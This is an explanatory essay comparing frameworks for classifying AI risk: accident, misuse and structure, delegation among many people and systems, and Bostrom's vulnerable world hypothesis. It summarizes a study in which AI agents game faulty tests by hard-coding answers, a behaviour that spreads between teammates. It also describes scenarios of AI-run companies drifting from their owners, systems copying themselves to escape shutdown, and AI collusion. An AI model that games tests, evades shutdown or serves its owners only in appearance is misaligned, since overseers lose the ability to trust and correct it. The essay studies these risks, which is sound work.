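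Under the EU definition, a modest model that runs deep inside a power grid may not count as posing systemic risk, while a huge model that few people use may. A model could also lose that status when rivals overtake it, even if people use it as before. Hacker and colleagues accept that a computing threshold can be a practical way to decide which companies have legal duties, since it is easy to check, but they object to including advanced capability in the definition of systemic risk. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives more weight to reach by applying its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

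The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

In the terms of the three-way split, loss of control is mostly accident risk and the others are mostly misuse. None of the four is mainly about links between institutions or competitive pressure. Companies that follow the code must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, which could include many institutions failing together. Hacker and colleagues think it uncertain whether companies will consider problems such as large-scale discrimination in practice. (The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" in yet another sense, for broad social effects such as job losses.)

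The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the European Commission fine their providers from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one passage, the team that enforces the Digital Services Act would handle initial investigations of AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. According to Hacker and colleagues, the computing threshold was also under review.

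### Feedback loops as a category

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to bring the study of complex systems into structural risk itself. Kilian divides it into three classes:

- **Structural causes:** existing conditions make AI more dangerous. For example, competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly, or the custom of sharing software freely gives hostile states a powerful system.
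- **AI causes:** AI makes the surrounding conditions more dangerous. Social media algorithms may push voters towards extremes, and better sensors may weaken nuclear deterrence.
- **Feedback loops:** each change provokes another. China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and this created a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

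Structural causes and AI causes correspond to the two directions of influence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and to a similar division by the researcher Sam Clarke. Kilian gives feedback loops their own class because they can escalate dangerously. He admits that the classification is something of a "chicken-and-egg problem", since loops consist of causes from the other two classes. The classes are also so broad that his examples of AI causes include somebody using AI to design a biological weapon, which is a clear case of misuse.

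The emphasis on loops is still useful, because we can't tell from a list of causes whether a process will die out or keep growing. Suppose a country spends an extra 10 units on military AI, its rival responds with 8, and the country responds to that with 6.4. Each response is 20% smaller than the last, so the combined increase levels off at 50. If each response were 10% larger than the last, spending would keep rising until one side ran out of money or changed policy. The two cases have the same causes and participants, and differ only in how strongly each side reacts.

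Kilian doesn't measure this, but he proposes an index that would track how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces adopt it, how dependent people become on it, and whether governments make good policy. Such an index might show that several worrying trends are rising together, but not how much one drives another. To study that, Kilian suggests simulating companies and governments, though the results would depend heavily on how researchers assume each side responds.

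*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a loop that would be easier to study. Officials ask a language model for advice on a hard problem, such as housing policy. Because the problem is hard, they can't easily tell when the advice is bad, so they notice few mistakes and trust the model more. They then check it less and use it more widely, and other organizations take their confidence as a reason to do the same. Pilditch argues that harm can therefore grow much faster than one would expect from simply counting bad decisions. He thinks the same forces could also spread good practice if organizations first found out which problems the models handle well.

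## The view that risks differ by how many people and AI systems are involved

An official who asks one language model for advice on housing policy can test it before relying on it. If a hundred officials use models from several companies, and the models read one another's reports, testing each model separately may reveal little about how the models will behave together.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how to keep AI from causing human extinction, sorts research problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. It treats the use of AI as delegation, in which one or more people hand a task or decision to one or more AI systems.

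### Four kinds of delegation

The simplest case has one person and one AI system. Critch and Krueger compared it to a chief executive, Alice, who delegates work to an employee, Bob. Alice has to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building access if he starts behaving erratically. A shop owner who lets an AI system handle the accounts faces the same three problems.

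When one person delegates to several AI systems, a command that is safe to give to any one of them may be unsafe to give to all of them at once. For example, an electricity company might safely switch off any one of the fifty systems that run its power stations, but cause a blackout by switching them all off together. If only some of the systems shut down when told to, the rest may become dangerous because they are running without others they need to operate safely.

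Several people may also share control of one system. Suppose a committee oversees an AI system that distributes a region's electricity, and one member begins to suspect it is faulty. She may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the others could vote against her, and the system could find out and make itself harder to switch off. Critch and Krueger therefore wanted such committees to be able to talk in private. They also thought that rivals who could share control of one system would have less reason to race to build their own.

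Self-driving cars are an example involving several people and several AI systems. Each car has to protect its passenger well enough that people keep buying from its maker, but it also has to take everyone else on the road into account. Even if every car does both, thousands of them together may cause a traffic jam.

For each kind of delegation, Critch and Krueger examined three human abilities:

- **Comprehension:** understanding how an AI system works and what it will do.
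- **Instruction:** telling the system what it should do.
- **Control:** keeping or regaining control when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by unplugging the system.

Understanding, instructing and controlling an AI system are hard even when there is only one. Researchers made a toy turtle that image-recognition software classified as a rifle from almost every angle, a mistake nobody would predict from how people see. With several systems, people also have to understand the messages the systems send each other. With several owners, a company may need to check that a rival's system is safe without seeing the rival's secrets, and the members of a committee may disagree about what to tell a system to do. Control also becomes harder, because it isn't obvious what shutting down a system means if it can first send a copy of its code to another one.

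The agenda lists 29 research directions, of which 12 concern one person and one system and only 4 concern several of each. Critch and Krueger described problems in controlling several systems on one person's behalf but couldn't yet suggest where to start. This probably reflects how little technical work existed on cases with several people or systems, which they thought deserved more attention.

### Why success with one system may not be enough

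Critch and Krueger doubted that an arrangement in which one person delegates to one powerful AI system would last long. If somebody builds a system that reliably does what its owners want, outsiders will seek some control over it, and the owners may disagree about how to use it. The makers can earn money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this the "multiplicity thesis". If the thesis is right, learning how to make one system serve one person will soon lead to many systems serving many people, whether or not anyone has studied how those systems interact.

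AI systems that each serve their owner well can still cause harm together. Suppose ten factories each ask an AI system whether to add a night shift. The shift would earn a factory $10,000 a week, but its pollution would cost all ten factories $2,000 each. Every system correctly advises its owner to add the shift, and a more accurate system would do the same, because the owner gains $8,000 whatever the others do. Once all ten add the shift, each owner earns $10,000 a week from it but loses $20,000 to pollution.

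It may also be unclear whose job it was to prevent the harm. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, one group runs a powerful system that is controllable only because it lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, which the system finds and uses to gain that ability. Even if both groups had tested their own work carefully, neither would have been responsible for testing the combination.

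Progress on the simplest case could therefore make the world less safe for a while if it encourages companies to release systems before anyone understands how they interact. Critch and Krueger still considered that progress necessary, because people who can't get one system to serve one person are unlikely to manage many systems that serve many people.

As grounds for optimism, Critch and Krueger cited the Montreal Protocol, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had done, and noted that countries signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. That was quick for a treaty, but would be very slow for a technology that changes every few months. Critch and Krueger also pointed to the engineers who maintain the internet's common protocols without a formal hierarchy. They didn't predict whether similar efforts would succeed with AI, and argued only that it would be wise to prepare.

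### The production web

On March 31, 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains a story about a future economy that he called the "production web":

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that is good at both language and planning, and technology companies turn it into software that helps managers.
2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
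3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and similar industries trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need anything from companies outside the group.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all of the group's workers, who get generous retirement packages.
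5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
6. People eventually realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies, whose facilities are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

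Critch retold the story with different companies and institutions taking the steps. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or decline. Competition to produce more, faster, leads to the same ending each time. Critch wrote the endings to match, so the versions explain his idea but aren't evidence for it.

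He called such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to leave. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, explained that this approach means looking at a market's monopolies, unions and regulation more than at what particular firms do.

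Other AI safety researchers objected that the disaster requires AI systems that don't serve their owners. A system that did would notice that its company's shareholders were about to run out of food and oxygen, warn them, and spend the company's money on keeping them alive. Such systems could also help owners negotiate with each other. One critic added that a few large governments could force companies to slow down, and would have good reason to if their own AI advisers told them that everyone was going to die.

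Critch replied that serving an owner is a matter of degree. He described an automated chief executive that regularly meets with its board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch also warned against treating a nearly perfect system as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

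His critics answered that a system which keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a clear example of a system that doesn't serve its owner. By this point the two sides agreed on much of what might happen. They disagreed mainly about whether researchers should work on making systems more faithful or on helping their owners reach agreements.

The critics seem to have the better argument about extinction, because every owner would lose and a competent adviser should foresee it. Their argument is weaker when the losses are uneven. The ten factory owners could all gain from an agreement to ban night shifts. But if three of the factories were upwind of the others and escaped the pollution, the owners of those three would have no reason to sign, and loyal advisers would tell them so.

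### Comparison with the three-way split

Counting people and systems has a practical advantage over sorting risks into accidents, misuse and structure, because it doesn't require judging intentions. Regulators can often find out how many companies use a kind of AI system long before a court could establish what any of those companies intended.

Counting the people and AI systems still involves some judgment. Critch and Krueger treated a company or government as one person if it is organized well enough to act like one, but they left open how to decide this. They treated AI systems as separate if each exchanges much more information internally than it does with the others. A company could therefore move into a different category if its directors stopped acting together, or if a faster connection let its AI systems exchange much more information with each other.

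A larger weakness is that the number of parties tells us little about motive. Both accidents and misuse can happen in all four cases, as these invented examples show:

| | Accident | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **One person, one system** | An assistant misunderstands a request and deletes a customer's files. | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write phishing messages. |
| **One person, several systems** | A company's delivery robots get in each other's way and block a fire exit. | A fraudster runs thousands of fake accounts. |
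| **Several people, one system** | Hospital departments give a shared scheduling system conflicting orders, and it leaves the emergency room short of staff. | One member of a committee secretly changes a shared system to favor his own company. |
| **Several people, several systems** | Two self-driving cars from different makers swerve in the same direction and collide. | Rival sellers use their pricing software to fix prices. |

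Critch and Krueger covered motive in a separate list of ways that AI humanity can't survive might come into use. One entry covers developers who release such AI deliberately, out of indifference, malice or confusion. Readers need both classifications to identify who is involved and why they acted.

Structural risk overlaps most with the many-to-many case in the last row of the table, but only partly. A company that releases an untested assistant because its rivals are close behind creates a danger that involves one user and one system but has a structural cause. The collision involves several people and several systems, but one maker might be able to prevent it by changing its software, so the risk could pass the single-agent test. Critch considered Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk fairly close to his own, but thought they had paid too little attention to the feedback that keeps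 a harmful process going. Google DeepMind later borrowed the many-to-many case for its own framework.

### Experiments with several AI systems

In 2020 there was little experimental evidence about how advanced AI systems would behave together. A report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), collected some and added a distinction that counting can't provide. It sorts failures by what the systems want and by whether people want them to cooperate:

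- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** systems with different goals fail to cooperate, although some could have done better without making any of the others worse off.
- **Collusion:** systems cooperate when people want them to compete, for example in a market.

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, in simulated traffic. They trained one copy to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, the American convention, and the other by moving left, the Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. Each convention works well if everybody follows it, so neither model was at fault by the standard it had learned. This is good evidence for Critch and Krueger's main argument, although the researchers built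 the clash into the experiment.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. They were more worried about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable. A system that serves its owner more effectively does not help people whose interests conflict with the owner's, and better communication also makes collusion easier.

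A much larger study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined whether bad behavior spreads from one system to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test, such as by writing a program that recognized the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

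In most of the experiments, the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could see a record of the programs that their teammates had submitted, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". The results below for that model come from several experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing in the record yet | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
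| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The 33% is surprising because those agents had no teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who worked alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while four of 68 did so in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. Much of the early cheating therefore came from what agents had learned about how the system would judge their code, before they had any contact with each other.

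To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work had labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well in teams where the system had already accepted a cheat. In those teams, 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

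Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the rates could be quite different in ordinary office work.

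The study is strong evidence that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves in a group, because the same model with the same rule went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating. It is weaker evidence that well-behaved systems can produce a bad result together, since the agents that cheated were disobeying their instructions. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This supports Critch's critics, at least for this kind of failure, because a sufficiently reliable system didn't copy its teammates' cheating. But greater reliability wouldn't have helped the two drivers, who were each following the rule they had learned.

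## The view that risks differ by what a technology makes possible

Counting the people and AI systems involved leaves out how much damage the technology lets them do. Ten thousand angry people could probably destroy a civilization with nuclear bombs, but not with kitchen knives. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sorts dangers by what a technology makes easy or tempting. The paper is about inventions in general and mentions AI only occasionally.

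The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces the idea to Bertrand Russell, who asked the House of Lords in 1945 whether a scientific society must inevitably destroy itself. Bostrom's draft of the paper was circulating by November 2018, and he thanked Dafoe, who worked at the same institute, for comments. Dafoe included a slide on the hypothesis in the January 2019 talk that listed structural sources of risk.

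### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom thought was due more to luck than to good judgment.

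Bostrom's main thought experiment begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the secret. In the version Bostrom called optimistic, the police confiscate glass and batteries and may execute people on the spot for keeping them, but people still abandon the cities.

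The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
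2. **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their own security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

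### Four ways a technology could be ruinous

In **type 1**, mass destruction becomes too easy, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a germ that kills billions in the same time, one successful team would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, because of hatred, delusion or a wish to see what happens. He called these people the "apocalyptic residual". One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide.

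In **type 2a**, destruction stays difficult, but the few who can cause it have strong reasons to do so. Bostrom's example is an extreme case of crisis instability, in which submarines are easy to find, missile launches are hard to detect, and whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. The Cold War may have come closer to this than most people realized. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Governments might also attack for profit, for example if new manufacturing methods made other countries' raw materials much more valuable.

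In **type 2b**, nobody can do much damage alone, but many people each gain by doing a little. Bostrom imagined a climate so sensitive that greenhouse gases would warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Drivers and factory owners would still have the same reasons to burn fuel.

In **type 0**, people use a technology in good faith and cause a catastrophe because it carries a hidden risk. Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954, a new bomb, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the calculation about the atmosphere had been wrong instead, the 1945 test would have ended all life on land. Bostrom's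 clearer example is a hypothetical physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

| Bostrom's type | What makes the technology ruinous | Closest category in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Misuse |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | Structural |
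| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Structural |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people overlook a hidden danger | Accident |

### Where the match fails

Type 0 is narrower than accident risk. Suppose the scientists of 1945 had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to rule it out. They might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Since nobody would have intended such a disaster, the three-way split would treat it as an accident with a structural cause. Bostrom counted it as type 2a, because he reserved type 0 for bad luck that would strike even if everyone coordinated. He thought a race to build superintelligence could be type 2a for the same reason, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an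 unsafe system and losing to somebody more reckless.

Misuse doesn't fit neatly into type 1 either. A dictator who uses weapons to kill much of the population and stay in power is misusing them by any ordinary standard. But Bostrom described several regimes doing this at once as a special case of type 2a, because they would be powerful actors following their incentives.

Type 1 also looks partly structural. If 8,000 people are each ready to destroy a city, arresting one of them barely reduces the danger, so the risk fails the single-agent test even though every attack would be a crime with an obvious culprit. Bostrom attributed civilization's exposure to two "structural properties" of the world order, gaps in policing and in global governance.

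The two sets of categories don't match because Bostrom classified possible technologies by the conditions that would make them ruinous, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe classified the causes of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories apply even to a single car crash, which is far too small for Bostrom's. One technology can also belong to several of Bostrom's types. For example, the same AI model might help a lone attacker design a disease and help a navy find submarines, and these would be different vulnerabilities.

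### Two problems that share the name "structural"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the pressure to strike first in a nuclear crisis alongside the loss of jobs and privacy. They also cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol together as signs that countries can cooperate. These are quite different problems. The missile treaty bound two superpowers, whereas the ozone agreement had to change what manufacturers did worldwide. The loss of jobs and privacy is closer to type 2b than to type 2a, though on a much smaller scale than Bostrom had in mind.

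An agreement to limit small harms by many actors can still work if some of them cheat. If a ban stops 95% of the emissions of a harmful gas, the other 5% may be tolerable, and governments can fine the offenders afterwards. But if eight of the nine nuclear-armed states honor a ban on first strikes and the ninth strikes first, a nuclear war still starts, and fining that state afterwards would not help.

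Changing people's attitudes is more promising when only a few people are involved. Bostrom observed that a first-strike problem would be far less alarming between countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden. For type 2b, he imagined an action that saves each person some share of their income but ruins civilization if half the world does it. He guessed that a saving of under 1% might tempt that many people. If everyone became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt half the world instead of 1%, this would prevent only the disasters in which the saving was between 1% and 2%.

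A government that knows only that a risk is structural therefore can't tell whether to negotiate with one rival or tax many companies.

### Policing and world government

Bostrom considered four general remedies, the first of which was to restrict technology. He thought that stopping all invention was unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he thought it made sense to slow dangerous work, such as developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and to speed up protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks. This could delay the danger, but would not help for long if a defense is much harder to invent than the weapon.

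Bostrom's second remedy was to change people's motives, which he thought would do little against type 1. Suppose 8,000 people would each use a new weapon once, and nobody knows whether devastating civilization would take one attack or several thousand. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each doubling from 1 to 8,000, then changing enough people's motives to halve the number of attackers helps only if that number is between 4,000 and 8,000. The chance of that is about 8%, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5% to 10%.

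That left preventive policing and global governance. To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. He chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

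Policing of this kind mainly addresses type 1. Most type 2b problems need only ordinary regulation, provided that enough states agree to it. For type 2a, Bostrom wanted a global authority strong enough to forbid states from using the technology destructively, and wrote that the solution then "becomes trivial". Creating that authority would be hard, because states that can't agree to disarm will also struggle to agree on an authority that can disarm them. Bostrom knew this, and pointed out that decades of effort had achieved only limited nuclear disarmament. He noted that, in theory, one dominant superpower could enforce the ban instead. Neither policing nor a global authority deals directly with type 0, where more caution and study may help, as long as nobody less careful goes ahead.

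A remedy for one type can also make another worse. Bostrom thought better domestic surveillance could plausibly aggravate type 2a, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. He found it equally plausible that surveillance would help, for example by making arms treaties easier to verify.

### Is the danger real?

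Some critics doubt that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the theoretical lethality of weapons. Lethality rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) argues that few people want a global catastrophe, and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing.

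Hanson's evidence is good evidence against the claim that the trend is already visible, but Bostrom didn't claim this, and we can learn only a little about future weapons from past ones. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. But our ignorance about future technologies doesn't support the hypothesis either. Nielsen pointed out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. He thought that people's opinions of it depend heavily on their training, since physicists, unlike economists, are used to simple rules having shocking results.

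### Surveillance and tyranny

The most serious objection is that surveillance and world government could themselves be a permanent disaster. Bostrom admitted that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he concentrated on a new argument for such powers, partly because he thought the dangers were already well known. Hanson objected that someone who looks for new benefits of government should also look for new dangers. He worried that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, since one can imagine extreme disasters from too much government as well as from too little.

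Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, were more concerned about who would be in charge. In their view, whoever defines "humanity" and the threats to it gains a great deal of power, and a global security elite could present its own interests as everyone's.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argued that surveillance might create the people it is supposed to catch. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and the arithmetic above suggests that doubling the number of potential attackers might not raise the danger very much. The increase would matter more if the attackers were powerful officials rather than isolated individuals.

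Ćirković preferred to map future technologies in advance, so that people could identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom called "black balls", and avoid developing them. That would be less oppressive than mass surveillance, but a map of the worst possible weapons would also be useful to an attacker. Bostrom had noted that studying a risk can increase it in this way.

Bostrom's defenders reply that critics have misread him. Futurism's *Big Brother*, for example, reported after his 2019 TED talk that he thought mass surveillance "will be necessary". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022) pointed out that Bostrom's claim was conditional. He thought the strength of the case for surveillance depended on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis was, and he didn't judge whether that case outweighed the case against. Ćirković also thought Hobson and Corry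 had misunderstood Bostrom on this point.

This is a fair correction, but Bostrom's argument about timing weakens it. He warned that a laboratory might publish a dangerous result and leave governments only hours or days to react, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments would therefore have to build the system before they knew whether they needed it, and keep it on standby. Bostrom acknowledged that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. He suggested designing the system so that several independent groups must consent before it operates, and so that officials see only the information they need. He also argued that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

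Nielsen was very reluctant to accept Bostrom's panopticon, but wanted to know whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees of liberty. Apple had far more information about him than the East German secret police had about most citizens, and he was surprised by how little harm it seemed to have done. However, Apple can't imprison anyone, so the comparison isn't very reassuring about governments. Nielsen didn't offer a design, but thought surveillance could be improved because it has so little outside oversight today.

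Bostrom suggested starting with much narrower measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. These measures wouldn't require anyone to wear a camera, but they would cover only some of the dangers, perhaps for a limited time.

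## Is structure a kind of risk or a way of looking at any risk?

A DNA supplier that checks its orders carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. If a terrorist then buys from the less careful supplier, the attack is misuse, but competition helped make it possible. Whether the risk of the attack is also "structural" depends on what the word means.

Structure can be a category alongside accidents and misuse, in which case it makes sense to ask how much of the danger from AI is structural. It can also be a perspective, a way of looking at how incentives and surroundings contribute to any risk, including the risk from a terrorist. Asking for the structural share then makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about a "structural perspective", but their title listed structure with accidents and misuse, which made it easy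 to read as a third category. Kilian later divided structural risk into classes, and Google DeepMind defined it as a category.

Harms are hard to divide into structural and accidental shares, because one harm can have both kinds of cause. Suppose investigators study 100 self-driving car crashes and conclude that 60 wouldn't have happened if the companies had been under less pressure, and that 80 wouldn't have happened with better software. At least 40 crashes must belong to both groups. The investigators could defensibly call 60% of the crashes structural and 80% accidents, although the figures add up to 140%. To get shares that add up to 100%, somebody has to decide which cause counts when a crash has both, and no further facts about the crashes will settle that.

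### Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the researchers Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone favored treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. They had been confused about where the category of structural risk ended, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. If structure is a perspective, they argued, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. One can still ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. In the example of the crashes, removing the pressure would prevent 60 of the 100, regardless of how many better software might prevent.

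They still thought it useful to name two groups of risks, which match the two directions of influence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described. Some examples in each group also involve malice or incompetence, and some don't:

| | With malice or incompetence | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| **AI risks with structural causes** | Engineers disable a car's emergency brake. Researchers publish a language model to gain a reputation, and others use it to spread misinformation. | Companies and armies hand control to AI systems, step by step, to stay competitive. |
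| **Non-AI risks partly caused by AI** | Cheap misinformation makes people distrust what they hear in a crisis. AI speeds up biotechnology, and bad actors get hold of it. | States learn to find each other's nuclear launch sites. Surveillance becomes more profitable. Large companies gain a bigger advantage over small ones. |

The entries in the right-hand column are the best argument for a separate category, since neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes them. They also suggest defining a risk as structural if it needs neither malice nor incompetence. But people will disagree about what counts as incompetence. If a general hands control to a system he doesn't understand, some could call him incompetent while others could say he is responding sensibly to his rivals.

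Clarke later came to doubt the whole exercise, writing in reply to a reader that the terminology mostly added an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of them. We could name each risk after whichever contributes most, but Clarke thought it "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means". The crashes present the same difficulty, because we can estimate what would happen without each cause, but the estimates overlap.

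### Krueger's attack on "accident" and "misuse"

David Krueger, who had written the agenda on delegation with Critch, took a much stronger position in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. He expected companies to release AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them. If a disaster followed, he argued, calling it an accident would excuse people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse would suggest that they had wanted a disaster, when most people don't want one but are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

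Krueger thought that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good introduction, although they argue in it that such proportions make no sense if structure is a way of looking at any risk. His claim is easier to defend if it means that better incentives would remove most of the risk, which could be true even if better engineering would also remove most of it.

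Most of the replies were about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was the usual cause of industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that "accident" often assigns more blame than "structural" does. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point. He worried that blaming developers would lead people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

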